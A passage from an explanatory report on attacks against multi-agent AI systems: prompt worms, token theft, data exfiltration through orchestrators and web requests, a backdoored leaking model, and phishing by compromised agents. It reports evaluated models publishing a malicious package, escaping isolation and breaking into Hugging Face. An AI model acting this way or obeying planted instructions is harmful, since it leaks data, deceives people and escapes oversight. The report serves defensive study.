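| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |
| Average | 51% | 82% | 55% | 63% |

GLM-5 and Nemotron resisted most direct messages but accepted nearly every skill package, presumably because agents routinely install add-ons and follow their set-up steps. Letting the infected agent retry after a failed first attempt also raised the worm's success rate, from 22 to 40 percent against Kimi-K2.5 and from 54 to 78 percent against DeepSeek-V3.2.

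Once the text was in the start-up file, no agent removed it, and it survived five restarts in all 90 trials that tested this. Zhang and colleagues also tested the worm on chains of up to five hops, where it averaged 4.8 hops through skill packages, 4.1 through web pages and 3.0 through direct messages. It travelled the shortest distance through direct messages because each model reworded the text a little, until an instruction from a coordinator had become a suggestion from a peer.

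Blocking harmful commands did not stop the spread. When the researchers restricted what agents could run, none of the attacker's tasks succeeded, but the text still entered the start-up file in 75 percent of trials, and the agent still passed it on in 70 percent. Zhang and colleagues call these agents asymptomatic carriers. A carrier's machine shows no harmful activity, though anyone who reads the channel can still see its messages.

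Running the agents' tools in a sandbox, a temporary and isolated environment, stopped the worm completely because their edits never reached the real start-up file. OpenClaw already included this option, but none of the 82 usable configuration files that Zhang and colleagues found on GitHub had it switched on. Public files may not be typical of the installations people run. Written warnings in the agent's instructions worked much less well. The strictest ones lowered the success rate from 65 to 37 percent.

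The test conditions favoured the worm. All the agents ran on one machine with default settings and talked through a simulated channel, and the researchers infected the first agent by hand. Zhang and colleagues expect the worm to spread more slowly in a real channel, where other messages would compete for the agent's attention and a person might notice a request to edit a start-up file. None of the five models came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so the results give little idea of how those companies' models would do.

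The weakness extends beyond OpenClaw. An adapted version of the worm succeeded in 57 percent of trials on Hermes Agent, a separately developed framework, with Minimax-M2.5 as the model. The skill route had succeeded in 91 percent of trials on OpenClaw with the same model.

### Credentials that open outside services

An agent often accesses an outside service with an OAuth token, a string that the service issues so that an application can use an account without knowing its password. An attacker who copies the token can usually use it from another machine, without any further need for the agent, until the token expires or someone revokes it.

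The 2025 breach of Drift, Salesloft's AI chat assistant for sales teams, shows how much access such tokens can give. Salesloft held tokens that connected Drift to customers' accounts with other services, including Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records.

Google's report *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a theft that ran from 8 August until at least 18 August 2025. An intruder used stolen Drift tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. The intruder queried support cases, customer accounts, users and sales opportunities.

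The intruder then searched the stolen data for more credentials, including passwords, Amazon cloud keys and tokens for the data platform Snowflake, which Google judged to be the main purpose of the theft. Any working credential could give access to another system unconnected to Drift. Google later found that the intruder had also used Drift tokens on 9 August to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. It advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

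Google's advisory refers to "numerous" Salesforce accounts and gives no total. The usual figure is more than 700 potentially affected organisations, which Austin Larsen, who co-wrote the advisory, gives in Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration*. That count may include organisations from which the intruder took no data.

Salesloft had noticed a problem by 20 August, 12 days after the first known theft, when it worked with Salesforce to revoke Drift's tokens. Its alert that day did not tell customers about the token theft, according to Krebs on Security (2025). Google warned the public on 26 August. McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft* reports that intruders were in Salesloft's development platform between March and June and took the tokens from there. Counting from March, the company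 took roughly five months to cut off access.

The intruder stole the keys that Drift's assistant used and did not have to trick its language model. The case is therefore evidence about the danger of agents' credentials, but not about models' obedience. Google found no flaw in Salesforce, which had accepted valid tokens from an application that its customers had approved. Kutscher reports the same pattern more widely in 2025, when attackers broke into software suppliers and used stolen secrets to enter their customers' systems.

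The theft was quiet but left evidence. Some connections came through Tor, a network that hides a user's location, and others carried unusual software names. The intruder deleted the query jobs, but Salesforce's logs survived, so customers' security teams could find the theft once they knew to check the activity of Drift's account.

### When spread sustains itself

Whether a self-spreading message dies out depends on the number of other agents that a compromised agent contacts before someone stops it (*c*) and the probability that a contacted agent complies and starts passing the message on (*q*). On average, one compromised agent leads to *cq* more in the first generation, (*cq*)² in the second, (*cq*)³ in the third, and so on.

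If *cq* is greater than 1, the spread sustains itself on average. If *cq* is less than 1, the spread dies out after reaching an average of 1/(1 − *cq*) agents, including the first. A small outbreak can depart from these averages. With five contacts and a 30 percent chance of compliance, *cq* is 1.5, but the first agent will still fail with all five contacts about 17 percent of the time.

Spread sustains itself once *q*, the share of contacted agents that comply, exceeds 1/*c*, where *c* is the number of agents each compromised agent contacts. This threshold is 20 percent with five contacts and 1 percent with 100. A model that rarely complies can therefore be safe in a small team but still sustain an outbreak in a large network where agents contact many others.

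Microsoft's relay message was exactly at the threshold. Each agent forwarded it to one other agent and every agent complied, so *c* and *q* were both 1, and the message kept passing from agent to agent without the number of copies in circulation growing.

For AgentWorm, Zhang and colleagues assumed five contacts in each round of interaction. That gives 2.0 new infections per infected agent for Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant model, and 4.2 for Minimax-M2.5. They then projected the spread across 40,000 OpenClaw agents. Infections settled at 95 to 97 percent of the population if operators cleaned 5 percent of infected agents each round, and still at 37 to 58 percent if they cleaned half. But nobody measured the contact rate, and the compliance rates come from a test that favoured the worm, so the projection is better evidence about how the infection model behaves than about what would happen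 to real OpenClaw users.

Compliance can also change during an outbreak. On Microsoft's platform, one agent wrote a privacy manifesto that became a top post, and other agents later echoed its language when refusing attacks that had worked before. Microsoft Research treats this as an early sign of resistance but gives no figure for any drop in compliance. Still, the episode suggests that a warning can spread through the same channels as an attack and lower *q*.

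A single value of *cq* treats all agents alike, which can hide the danger. Matsuoka gives an example with two classes: networked agents, which can write messages and shared memory, and isolated agents, which have less contact with others but read some of what the networked agents produce. The table gives the average number of lasting new compromises that one compromised agent causes before someone removes it.

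| Direction of spread | Without controls | With controls |
|---|---|---|
| Networked to networked | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Networked to isolated | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Isolated to networked | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Isolated to isolated | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| Spectral radius | 1.092 | 0.381 |

Without controls, a compromise would die out in either class if the class were alone, because 0.75 and 0.45 are both below 1. Together, the classes keep it going. Suppose an attacker compromises one networked agent:

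1. Spread among networked agents brings the total to 4 on average, which is 1/(1 − 0.75).
2. Those 4 compromise 1.6 isolated agents, at 0.40 each.
3. Spread among isolated agents raises the 1.6 to about 2.9, which is 1.6/(1 − 0.45).
4. Those 2.9 compromise 1.6 new networked agents, at 0.55 each.

One compromised networked agent has led to 1.6 others through the isolated class, so the spread grows. In general, when spread would die out within each class alone, the two classes together sustain it if the product of the cross-class numbers exceeds the product of the amounts by which the within-class numbers fall short of 1. Here the cross-class product is 0.40 × 0.55, or 0.22, and the product of the shortfalls is 0.25 × 0.55, or about 0.14.

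The spectral radius expresses the same result as growth per generation. It is the largest eigenvalue of the two-by-two matrix that holds the four numbers, and it is the factor by which the expected number of compromised agents eventually multiplies from one generation to the next:

½ × [0.75 + 0.45 + √((0.75 − 0.45)² + 4 × 0.40 × 0.55)] = 1.092

At that rate the number grows slowly, doubling about every eight generations. Matsuoka's controls, which include isolating messages and removing compromised agents faster, cut the factor to 0.381, so each generation is well under half the size of the last.

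Matsuoka made up all eight input values, so neither 1.092 nor 0.381 is an estimate for a real system. The condition on the cross-class numbers is still useful, because a company that tested its networked agents and its isolated agents separately could find both groups safe and still have a system in which a compromise keeps spreading.

Neither calculation covers a single source that reaches many victims at once. The Drift intruder reached hundreds of companies' data without any agent passing anything to another, so a low *cq* would not have protected any of them. Nor would it protect people who install a popular skill that already contains hostile instructions.

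### What has happened outside laboratories

The evidence for self-spreading prompts comes from controlled tests. Researchers ran Morris II and AgentWorm on their own systems, and Microsoft tested its message on a sandboxed internal platform. The memory-poisoning experiments that Matsuoka reviews were also controlled. Another controlled test used a worm that planned ordinary break-ins with a language model. In week-long runs, it spread to about 20 of 33 deliberately vulnerable machines on average. Kutscher writes that Mandiant, based on its 2025 investigations, did not consider 2025 the year in which breaches directly resulted from AI.

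Hostile add-ons, by contrast, are already in circulation. Matsuoka cites a 2026 study that examined 98,380 public agent skills and confirmed 157 as malicious, including some that stole data and some that hijacked agents. The registries removed all 157 after the researchers reported them. The study did not find any skills that spread from agent to agent.

In another incident, a model that Anthropic was evaluating for cybersecurity skills published a malicious package on PyPI, a public registry of Python software. The evaluation was meant to be a simulation, but a misunderstanding had left internet access on. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. From one of these, which belonged to a security company, the package sent credentials to a collection point that the model had set up, and the model used them to get into further systems. The victims'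 software fetched the package automatically, so the spread did not depend on one agent persuading another.

Agents have also carried out conventional lateral movement on real systems. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They collected credentials and moved between cloud systems, the internal network and the tools that hold source code, according to The Hacker News' *AI Agents Are Rewriting the Rules of Lateral Movement* (2026). Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents, most of which failed.

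These agents were pursuing the evaluation's objective, and no outside attacker had hijacked them. About 1,200 of them were meant to work in isolation but had found a way to communicate through shared infrastructure, and roughly 700 later took part in the attack. According to Matsuoka, the agents also created GitHub access tokens with permission to change code and tried to use them to reach more credentials, but Hugging Face's execution policies blocked that step.

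## How data leaves through permitted channels

The Drift intruder copied tokens and logged in from elsewhere, which left traces in Salesforce's logs. An attacker who works through agents can leave the credentials alone and have the agents send the data themselves. Such a theft takes three steps: reaching the data, carrying it to an agent that can contact the outside world, and sending it out. In the four-agent company, each step is ordinary work:

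1. The records agent reads the restricted part of the database. It may do so because an authorised manager is using the system.
2. The orchestrator copies the result into an instruction for the notifier. Passing results between agents is its job.
3. The notifier emails the data to an outside address. The company lets it write to anyone, because staff deal with applicants, insurers and suppliers.

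Forbidding any of these steps outright would also stop legitimate work. The harm comes from combining them, which sends restricted data to an outsider because an outsider asked for it. Catching this requires a check that follows the data through all three steps, which is the idea behind information-flow controls.

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, uses "lethal trifecta" to describe a system that combines private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. In the four-agent company, these are split among three agents. The mail reader is exposed to strangers' text, the records agent can reach the private data, and the notifier can send it out. A security review that examined each agent separately could therefore approve them all.

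### OMNI-LEAK

Naik and colleagues measured the whole chain in their system of an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent. The database had a public table with data such as department names, and a private table with employees' social security numbers. When an unprivileged user was logged in, the database agent could not open the private table or learn that it existed. Direct requests for the numbers therefore failed however the user worded them, because the software rather than the model enforced the access rule.

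The attacker instead planted text in a department-name field of the public table. The database agent would read it when a privileged user asked a harmless question, such as which department an employee works in. When the attack succeeded, the orchestrator passed the social security numbers to the notification agent, which emailed them to the attacker.

The researchers ran this 3,000 times on each of five models. They wrote ten planted texts, each in two versions, one of which used knowledge of the database's layout. They combined these 20 texts with five harmless questions and three database sizes, and repeated each combination ten times. A run counted as a success only if the exact numbers reached the attacker's address, so a leak to a mistyped address counted as a failure.

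| Model | Queries per theft, layout known | Queries per theft, layout unknown | User's question answered correctly during attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 4–6 | 7–9 | 72–87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9–17 | 14–20 | 62–76% |
| GPT-4.1 | 17–23 | 34–56 | 62–78% |
| o4-mini | 500 with the smallest database, otherwise no thefts | No thefts | 76–91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No thefts | No thefts | 94–95% |

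The ranges cover the three database sizes. A few figures differ between the paper's main tables and its appendix. For GPT-4.1-mini with the largest database, for example, the main tables give 9 and the appendix gives 13. The o4-mini result amounts to one theft in 3,000 runs. Hiding the database's layout helped only a little, and a larger database gave no consistent protection.

The last column helps indicate how silent the attacks were. Without an attack, the models answered 92 to 100 percent of the questions correctly. During attacks, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash got more than a third wrong in some settings, so a user might well have noticed a problem. These averages include both failed and successful attacks, so they don't show how often a successful theft came with a correct answer.

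Claude Sonnet 4 often identified the planted text as suspicious and ignored it, but its resistance depended on how the data would leave. In two variants without a notification agent, the planted instructions were to copy the private data into the public table, where the attacker could read it. When the instructions used the database's layout, Claude Sonnet 4 complied about once per 9 to 15 queries. Without the layout, it leaked data at most once in 78 queries. Naik and colleagues suspect that its safety training covered phishing, making it more likely to resist instructions involving an unfamiliar email address, but they did not test this. Copying data into a public table also sends nothing outside, so a company that monitors only its outgoing mail would miss the leak.

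When the system mixed models, thefts were much more common with the weaker model in the sub-agent roles. With Claude Sonnet 4 as orchestrator and GPT-4.1-mini running the other two agents, the attacker succeeded once in every 6 to 16 queries. GPT-4.1-mini had reworded the planted request, so the orchestrator never received the original wording, which it might have flagged. With the models swapped, four of six settings produced no thefts, and the other two produced one theft in 84 queries and one in 250. This agrees with Wang and Mannby's finding that a strong orchestrator can fail when a weaker sub-agent reads the hostile material for it.

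### How a small chance per query adds up

Naik and colleagues' measure is the total number of runs divided by the number of successful ones, rounded up. If 5 of 500 runs succeed, the result is 100, meaning that an attacker would wait 100 queries on average. If each query has the same chance *p* of causing a leak, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak in *n* queries is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

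If each query has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 200 queries is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. The chance passes 50 percent after 69 queries. The average wait for the first success is longer, at 100 queries, because a few very long waits pull the average up.

The attack succeeds only when a privileged user asks a question that makes the database agent read the planted field. The paper gives the example of a 100-person company, where a success rate of 1 in 500 could leak data within five days. If everyone makes one query a day, that is 500 queries and a 63 percent chance of a leak. If only five employees have the required privilege, 500 such queries would take 100 working days at one a day each.

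The formula also does not account for differences between attacks. The measured rates are averages over ten texts, and some kinds of text never worked against a particular model. An attacker who planted one of those might never succeed, while an attacker with the best text would succeed sooner than the formula predicts. Either attacker needs only one success, because each theft took every number in the table.

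### What agents tell each other

An attacker may not have to arrange the middle step, because agents routinely pass on more data than the receiving agents need. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a scheduling agent that leaked nothing in the appointment confirmation it returned to the user, but included the patient's complete medical record in a message to another agent.

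One study built 1,000 tasks from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work, and ran each on five models, once with a single agent and once with a coordinator and a worker. This produced 4,979 usable pairs of runs. A typical task came with 29 private facts, of which the agents needed three. Any other private fact that appeared in a message, in shared memory or in the final answer counted as a leak.

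| Model | Leak in the final answer | Leak in messages between agents | Clean answer, but a leak inside the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 28% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 17% | 77% | 60% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27% | 68% | 41% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 41% | 75% | 34% |
| Mistral Large | 48% | 96% | 49% |
| All | 27% | 69% | 42% |

A company that checked only final answers would have thought the two-agent design safer, because the single agents leaked more often in their answers (43 percent). That check would have missed about 60 percent of the runs that leaked anywhere. El Yagoubi and colleagues write that it misses 41.7 percent of violations, but they divided by all runs, including those with no leak.

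Most of this over-sharing was unrelated to attacks. Messages between agents leaked data in 69 percent of harmless scenarios, 71 percent with a weak attack and 66 percent with a strong one. The paper attributes part of the high overall rate to attacks, but this breakdown doesn't support that.

The researchers stress that over-sharing inside a company is not the same as a breach, since the data may never reach an outsider. But it makes a later theft easier. If the orchestrator in the four-agent company habitually included full staff records in its instructions, someone who controlled only the notifier would not have to trick the records agent to get them. In a smaller test of 100 scenarios per model, agents also sent unneeded private facts directly to external tools in 62 to 86 percent of scenarios.

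In a separate set of tasks, a filter on the final answer cut leaks in that answer from 48 to 1 percent but left leaks in messages and memory at 31 percent. When the researchers applied the same kind of filter to internal messages and memory in 120 scenarios, leaks inside the system fell from 31.5 to 2.4 percent. The share of tasks completed also fell, from 78.6 to 73.9 percent, mostly because some agents needed the information that the filter removed.

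The models are old and the teams had only two agents, so the exact rates will not carry over to current systems. The leak count also relies heavily on a language model as judge, because agents usually paraphrased private facts instead of copying them. An expert who reviewed 100 of the detected leaks agreed with the judge on 94.

### An innocent go-between

An outsider who knows which agent to ask can exploit over-sharing to steal data. In a Microsoft Research test, an intermediary agent collected a target agent's medical details for the attacker.

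Each transfer was permitted. The target agent's principal had given it the details for ordinary purposes, such as keeping a medical schedule. The target could message other agents on the platform, and one of them had offered to help it settle in. The intermediary was reporting back to the agent that had given it the job.

When the intermediary rewrote the attacker's instruction, it also removed the clues that a filter might look for. Its opening message asked what the target's user hoped to achieve and whether anything was causing trouble, without mentioning health. That message was probably more persuasive than the attacker's terse instruction.

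Other agents on the platform also gave the attacker summaries of private messages, and one forwarded another agent's message within seconds. Microsoft Research gives no success rate, so the case shows that an innocent agent can pass private data to an attacker but not how often one would.

### Requests that carry data out

Email is an obvious way for data to leave, but any request to a website can also carry data, because the sender can put text in the web address. An agent that reads web pages makes such requests routinely.

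*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested this route with a single agent. The user asked the agent to summarise a web page. The agent's software automatically fetched the page's title, description and text, and the attacker had hidden instructions in one of these. The agent then sent a secret from its context to the attacker's server in a web request, and gave the user a summary.

The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of 480 runs, or 88 percent (the abstract gives 0.89). In 95 percent of those cases, the final answer looked harmless, so checking the answer would have missed the theft. In half of the runs, the agent was supposed to send the secret in one piece, and 97 percent of first requests in those runs contained it. Splitting the secret across several requests made the attack less reliable.

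The agent never contacted the attacker's server in 120 control runs with harmless pages. Lan and colleagues conclude that outgoing traffic is a warning sign with very few false alarms. The control runs are weaker evidence than they seem, because nothing on those pages mentioned the attacker's server. A company's agents contact many unfamiliar sites for good reasons, and this test did not measure how many false alarms those visits would cause.

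The researchers also compared defences, with 30 runs for each:

| Defence | Agent tried to send the secret | Secret left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Tags marking web text as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Warning in the agent's instructions | 67% | 67% |
| Both tags and warning | 57% | 57% |
| List of permitted web domains | 100% | 0% |
| Block on suspicious web addresses | 83% | 0% |
| Filter for words such as "password" | 23% | 0% |
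| Filter for random-looking strings | 0% | 0% |

The list of permitted domains gives the clearest result. The agent tried to send the secret every time, and the software blocked every attempt, regardless of the model's reasoning. The results for the two filters are harder to interpret. The filters inspected requests that the model had already written, so they should not have changed how often it tried, yet attempts fell sharply. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids such requests when a filter is active, but they don't explain how it would detect the filter.

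The 88 percent success rate is weak evidence about current products. The researchers tested only Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, which is a small and old model. They placed the secret in its context, gave it minimal instructions and spelled out how to call the web tool. They acknowledge that this favoured the attacker, but they call their rates a lower bound because the hostile texts were simple. They argue that more capable models might be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better, but they tested none. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, skilled people attacked much stronger models and succeeded far less often.

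A tampered model can send data out through the same channel without any hostile web page. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes a model trained so that, when particular topics came up in a conversation, the agent looked up the user's details in its memory and put them into what looked like a search request. The attacker's server answered with relevant material that also prompted the agent to collect more. According to Matsuoka, the triggers worked more than 94 percent of the time on three models, and the models' general ability fell by less than 1 percent. The user profiles were invented, and the attack needs an agent that can read stored memory and contact the attacker's server.

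Sometimes data leaks without anyone intending it. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) includes 22 test tasks in which an honest user asks an agent to perform an action, such as emailing a file or uploading it to Google Drive, and the file happens to contain passwords or keys. If the agent complies, the credentials reach the outside service, and a second copy stays in the local log of tool calls.

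### postmark-mcp: a mail tool that copied every message

The fake Postmark connector is a real example of the third step. The malicious code was a single line, added in version 1.0.16, that sent a blind copy of every email to a server the publisher controlled. The copies would have included anything an agent had gathered from other agents and put in an email.

The security company Koi found the code when its automated scanner flagged a change in the package's behaviour. The publisher had copied Postmark's genuine code and added the line. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates the malicious version to 17 September 2025. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, followed on 26 September.

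The attack was live, and Postmark describes the package as stealing users' emails. The number stolen is uncertain. Koi estimated 3,000 to 15,000 a day, which it calls a guess. It assumed that a fifth of about 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, giving 300 organisations, and that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day. ThaiCERT counted just over 1,643 downloads in total before the package disappeared, some presumably of the 15 earlier, harmless versions.

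The publisher deleted the package from npm without explanation after Koi contacted him. This prevented new downloads, but copies already installed kept sending email to the same server. Users had to remove the tool themselves and replace any passwords or keys they had emailed.

### EchoLeak: one email and no click

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions by searching their mail, files and chats. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains how his team at the security company Aim combined several weaknesses:

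1. An outsider sent an employee an email that contained instructions. The employee did not have to open it.
2. Later, the employee asked Copilot a question about work. Copilot searched for relevant material and retrieved the outsider's email along with internal documents.
3. Copilot followed the instructions and put confidential information into the web address of an image in its answer.
4. The employee's browser tried to load the image, which sent the information out.

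Microsoft had defences at several of these points, including a filter for hostile emails and a list of the domains from which Copilot's page could load images. The researchers got past the list because it included a Microsoft Teams service that fetched other web addresses on request. The browser sent its request to this permitted service, which then contacted the attacker's server.

This qualifies the best result in *Silent Egress*. Lan and colleagues tested their list of permitted domains against a server that was not on it, and they warn that attackers can also send data through legitimate sites. If attackers can use even one permitted service this way, the list won't stop them from taking data.

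Aim's researchers found the flaw before any known attacker did. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that they told Microsoft in January 2025 and Microsoft finished the fix in May, before they published their findings in June. According to Aim Labs' *EchoLeak*, Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected. The public record of the flaw, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), includes an assessment from the US cybersecurity agency CISA that also lists no exploitation. Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* calls it the first real-world exploit of its kind. It was real-world in the sense that it worked on a commercial product, but it has no known victims.

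Aim's accounts conflict on whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia writes that, to his team's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. According to Aim Labs' shorter page, companies could configure Copilot to ignore external emails. That would have kept the attacker's text out but made Copilot somewhat less useful.

Researchers have since found more ways to get data out of Copilot. Okemwa (2026), in *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing*, reports a flaw that exposed company files and login codes. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* covers CoSnitch, a chain of flaws exploited through malicious links and poisoned memory. The security company Varonis found the flaws, and Microsoft patched them.

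*ReLeak* (Simonovich, December 2026) describes three more attacks on Copilot that need only an email and no click. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) lists the three routes by which data could leave: an image address, a link to a saved file, and code that Copilot ran. The code ran in a sandbox that was supposed to block outgoing traffic but failed to. Microsoft closed all three routes between 17 September and 15 November, and the researchers know of no attacker who used them.

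## How a compromised agent deceives people and other agents

In the four-agent company, the notifier can email anyone, so an attacker who can make it send out staff records can also make it send false messages. For example, an applicant waiting to hear about a job might get a reply to her email, sent from the company's usual address. The reply names the job and asks her to upload her identity documents through a link that sends them to the attacker.

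This is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to obtain passwords, documents or money. A stranger has to imitate a trusted sender and guess what the target is expecting. Here the address and thread are real, and the details are accurate because the agent took them from the company's mail, so the applicant has little reason for suspicion except the request itself.

### What mail checks can verify

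Email systems use three common checks against forged senders:

- **SPF** (Sender Policy Framework) checks the server. A company publishes a list of servers that may send mail for its domain, and the receiving system checks that the message came from one of them.
- **DKIM** (DomainKeys Identified Mail) checks a signature. The company's mail system signs each message with a private key, and the receiving system verifies the signature with a public key that the company publishes. A valid signature also shows that nobody changed the signed parts on the way.
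- **DMARC** (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) connects these results to the address the reader sees. SPF or DKIM must pass for a domain that matches the one in that address. The company can also publish how it wants receivers to handle mail that fails.

An email that the notifier sends through a correctly configured company mail system passes all three checks, because the server is on the list, the signature is genuine and the domains match. *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026) describes a revision that became official in May 2026, but DMARC still concerns the use of a domain and cannot show who controls the account. KnowBe4's *Email Security Control Best Practices* points out that even a stranger can pass all three checks by registering a lookalike domain and configuring it correctly. A careful reader might spot the lookalike, but the notifier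 sends from the company's real address.

### Phishing from hijacked employee accounts

Attackers have long used hijacked work accounts in the same way, sending phishing emails to the account owner's colleagues and contacts. Researchers call this lateral phishing. In *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale*, Ho, Cidon and colleagues (2019) studied 113 million emails that employees of 92 organisations sent between April and October 2018. They found 1,902 phishing emails from 154 hijacked accounts in 33 organisations. They had chosen 23 of the organisations because of earlier reports of such attacks, so the other 69, chosen at random, better indicate how common the problem was. Ten of those 69 (14 percent) had at least one incident in the seven months.

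At least 11 percent of the attackers took over another employee's account. The true share is probably higher, because this figure includes only victims whose accounts also went on to send phishing emails. The median successful attacker contacted 542 fellow employees for each account they took over.

Most attackers made little use of the mailboxes they controlled. Only 7 percent of the 180 incidents involved messages tailored to the recipient or the organisation, and only three addressed recipients by name. The usual message mentioned a shared document or a problem with the recipient's account. Ho and colleagues suggest that tailoring wasn't worth the extra work. A language model removes much of that work because it can read an email thread and write a fitting reply in seconds.

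Thirty attackers deleted traces of their phishing emails within 30 seconds, and over 80 percent of incidents happened during the account's normal hours. Of the 107 attackers who received replies, 27 wrote back to reassure people who had doubts, so someone who replies to ask whether an email is genuine may be asking the attacker. A compromised agent that answers the company's mail could handle such questions routinely, so a phone call to a known number is a better check.

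The researchers also built a detector that gives most weight to how rare a linked website is and how many people receive the email. In a test on 87 million emails, it found 96 of 110 known incidents (87.3 percent), including 49 that nobody had reported. It raised fewer than four false alarms per million, but attacks are so rare that only 23.3 percent of its alerts were real attacks. The known incidents came from users' reports and the researchers' own detectors, so the 87.3 percent doesn't account for attacks that both missed. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their data is biased towards attacks on many people. The notifier's email to one applicant would be much harder to find this way.

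### Outsiders who receive the company's mail

About 59 percent of the 101,276 people who received these phishing emails were outside the hijacked account's organisation. Many had no close connection to the account, but 44 of the attackers wrote to at least a third of its recent contacts. A company's recent contacts include the customers, suppliers and applicants who have the most reason to expect its emails.

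Researchers have mostly tested AI-written phishing by posing as strangers. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam et al., 2026) tested 7,741 employees of a German university. Software searched the web for each person's email address, and small open-weight models then wrote a profile and a tailored email, for about three cents per email. Of the people who received one, 10.4 percent clicked the link. (The paper's headline figure is 10.0 percent because it divides by emails sent, although the paper's other rates divide by emails delivered.) About 4 percent clicked the link in generic emails. A researcher who spent up to seven minutes on each tailored email reached 24 percent, but with only 99 recipients.

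Among staff with public information online, personalisation by AI multiplied the click rate by roughly 1.5 to 2. In groups of about 300, about 7 percent of these staff clicked the generic AI-written email and about 5 percent clicked the generic human-written one. The paper concludes that personalisation nearly tripled the click rate, but its comparison is less fair because most of the generic emails went to staff with no public information online, who clicked less.

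More information did not make the emails more convincing. Staff with the longest profiles clicked 6.3 percent of the time, compared with more than 12 percent for the rest. Czybik and colleagues found that long profiles led the models to paraphrase and go off topic. So a compromised agent's access to a full mailbox may help an attacker less than expected, at least with small models. In an informal trial, ChatGPT produced better profiles.

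Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) report far higher rates in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*. Fully automated emails and emails written by human experts each had a click rate of 54 percent, compared with 12 percent for ordinary phishing emails. But this study had only 101 participants, split into four groups. They had volunteered, told the researchers where they worked or studied and in what field, and expected targeted marketing emails. The staff in Germany had instead received training material and a warning that a phishing exercise was coming. These differences could explain much of the gap.

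*Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing phishing from inside an organisation. The researchers worked with a large American university's security team, which sent simulated phishing messages to 9,129 employees from what looked like internal accounts. GPT-4 wrote half of the templates and a communications professional wrote the other half.

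| Email | Clicked, AI-written | Clicked, human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Bethany and colleagues: from the recipient's supervisor | 21.3% | 21.7% |
| Bethany and colleagues: event notice from a university address | 10.3% | 6.7% |
| Bethany and colleagues: job offer from an unknown colleague | 4.8% | 4.5% |
| Czybik and colleagues: generic, from outside | 3.7% | 4.1% |
| Czybik and colleagues: personalised, from outside | 10.4% | 24.2% |
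| Heiding and colleagues: personalised, to volunteers | 54% | 54% |

At the American university, the apparent sender seems to have mattered more than whether a person or a model wrote the email. About 11 percent of those who got the supervisor email entered data on the linked page, compared with about 1 percent of those who got the job offer. The emails also differed in topic, so trust in a supervisor may not explain the whole difference.

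People's own explanations also suggest that the sender mattered. The researchers sent a questionnaire to the 463 people who had entered data, and 34 answered. They agreed more strongly that the internal address had led them to trust the email (an average of 4.77 on a five-point scale) than that its urgency had (3.43). Some had discussed professional development with their supervisor earlier that day and then received the test email on that subject. This timing was a coincidence, but a compromised agent with access to the supervisor's mail or calendar could time such a message deliberately.

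*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) found a similar pattern in how people rated emails. Across 35 AI-written emails, people were less suspicious of those that were more personalised (a correlation of −0.49) and those with more credible senders (−0.44). The study measured opinions, which may not match what people would click on in a busy inbox.

Filters that judge an email's text give mixed results. In the German study, the university's commercial filter flagged 1 of 3,949 phishing emails. Heiding and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet classify 381 emails, and it was 97.25 percent accurate with no false alarms. The two tests used different emails, so they don't show how much better a language model would do on the same mail.

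Studies of AI-written phishing are now fairly common, but there are few tests of phishing sent by a compromised agent inside a working system, and none of the click rates above come from such a test. In all three studies the researchers controlled the sending, so no attacker had to get an agent to write and send the email. In a real attack, a newer model might refuse, or the company's own controls might block the message. The results from the American university suggest that recipients would be more likely to trust such an email, if it reached them, than one from a stranger.

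### The agent's own principal

The person an agent works for is in some ways easier to deceive than an outsider. The manager in the four-agent company uses the system so that she doesn't have to read the inbox. If the orchestrator tells her that a supplier has changed its bank details, she may have no other account of what the supplier wrote. Wang and Mannby's orchestrators were in the same position when they saw only a worker's report, and they nearly always repeated its errors. The manager may be more sceptical, but she can't compare the orchestrator's report with the supplier's message unless she opens the inbox.

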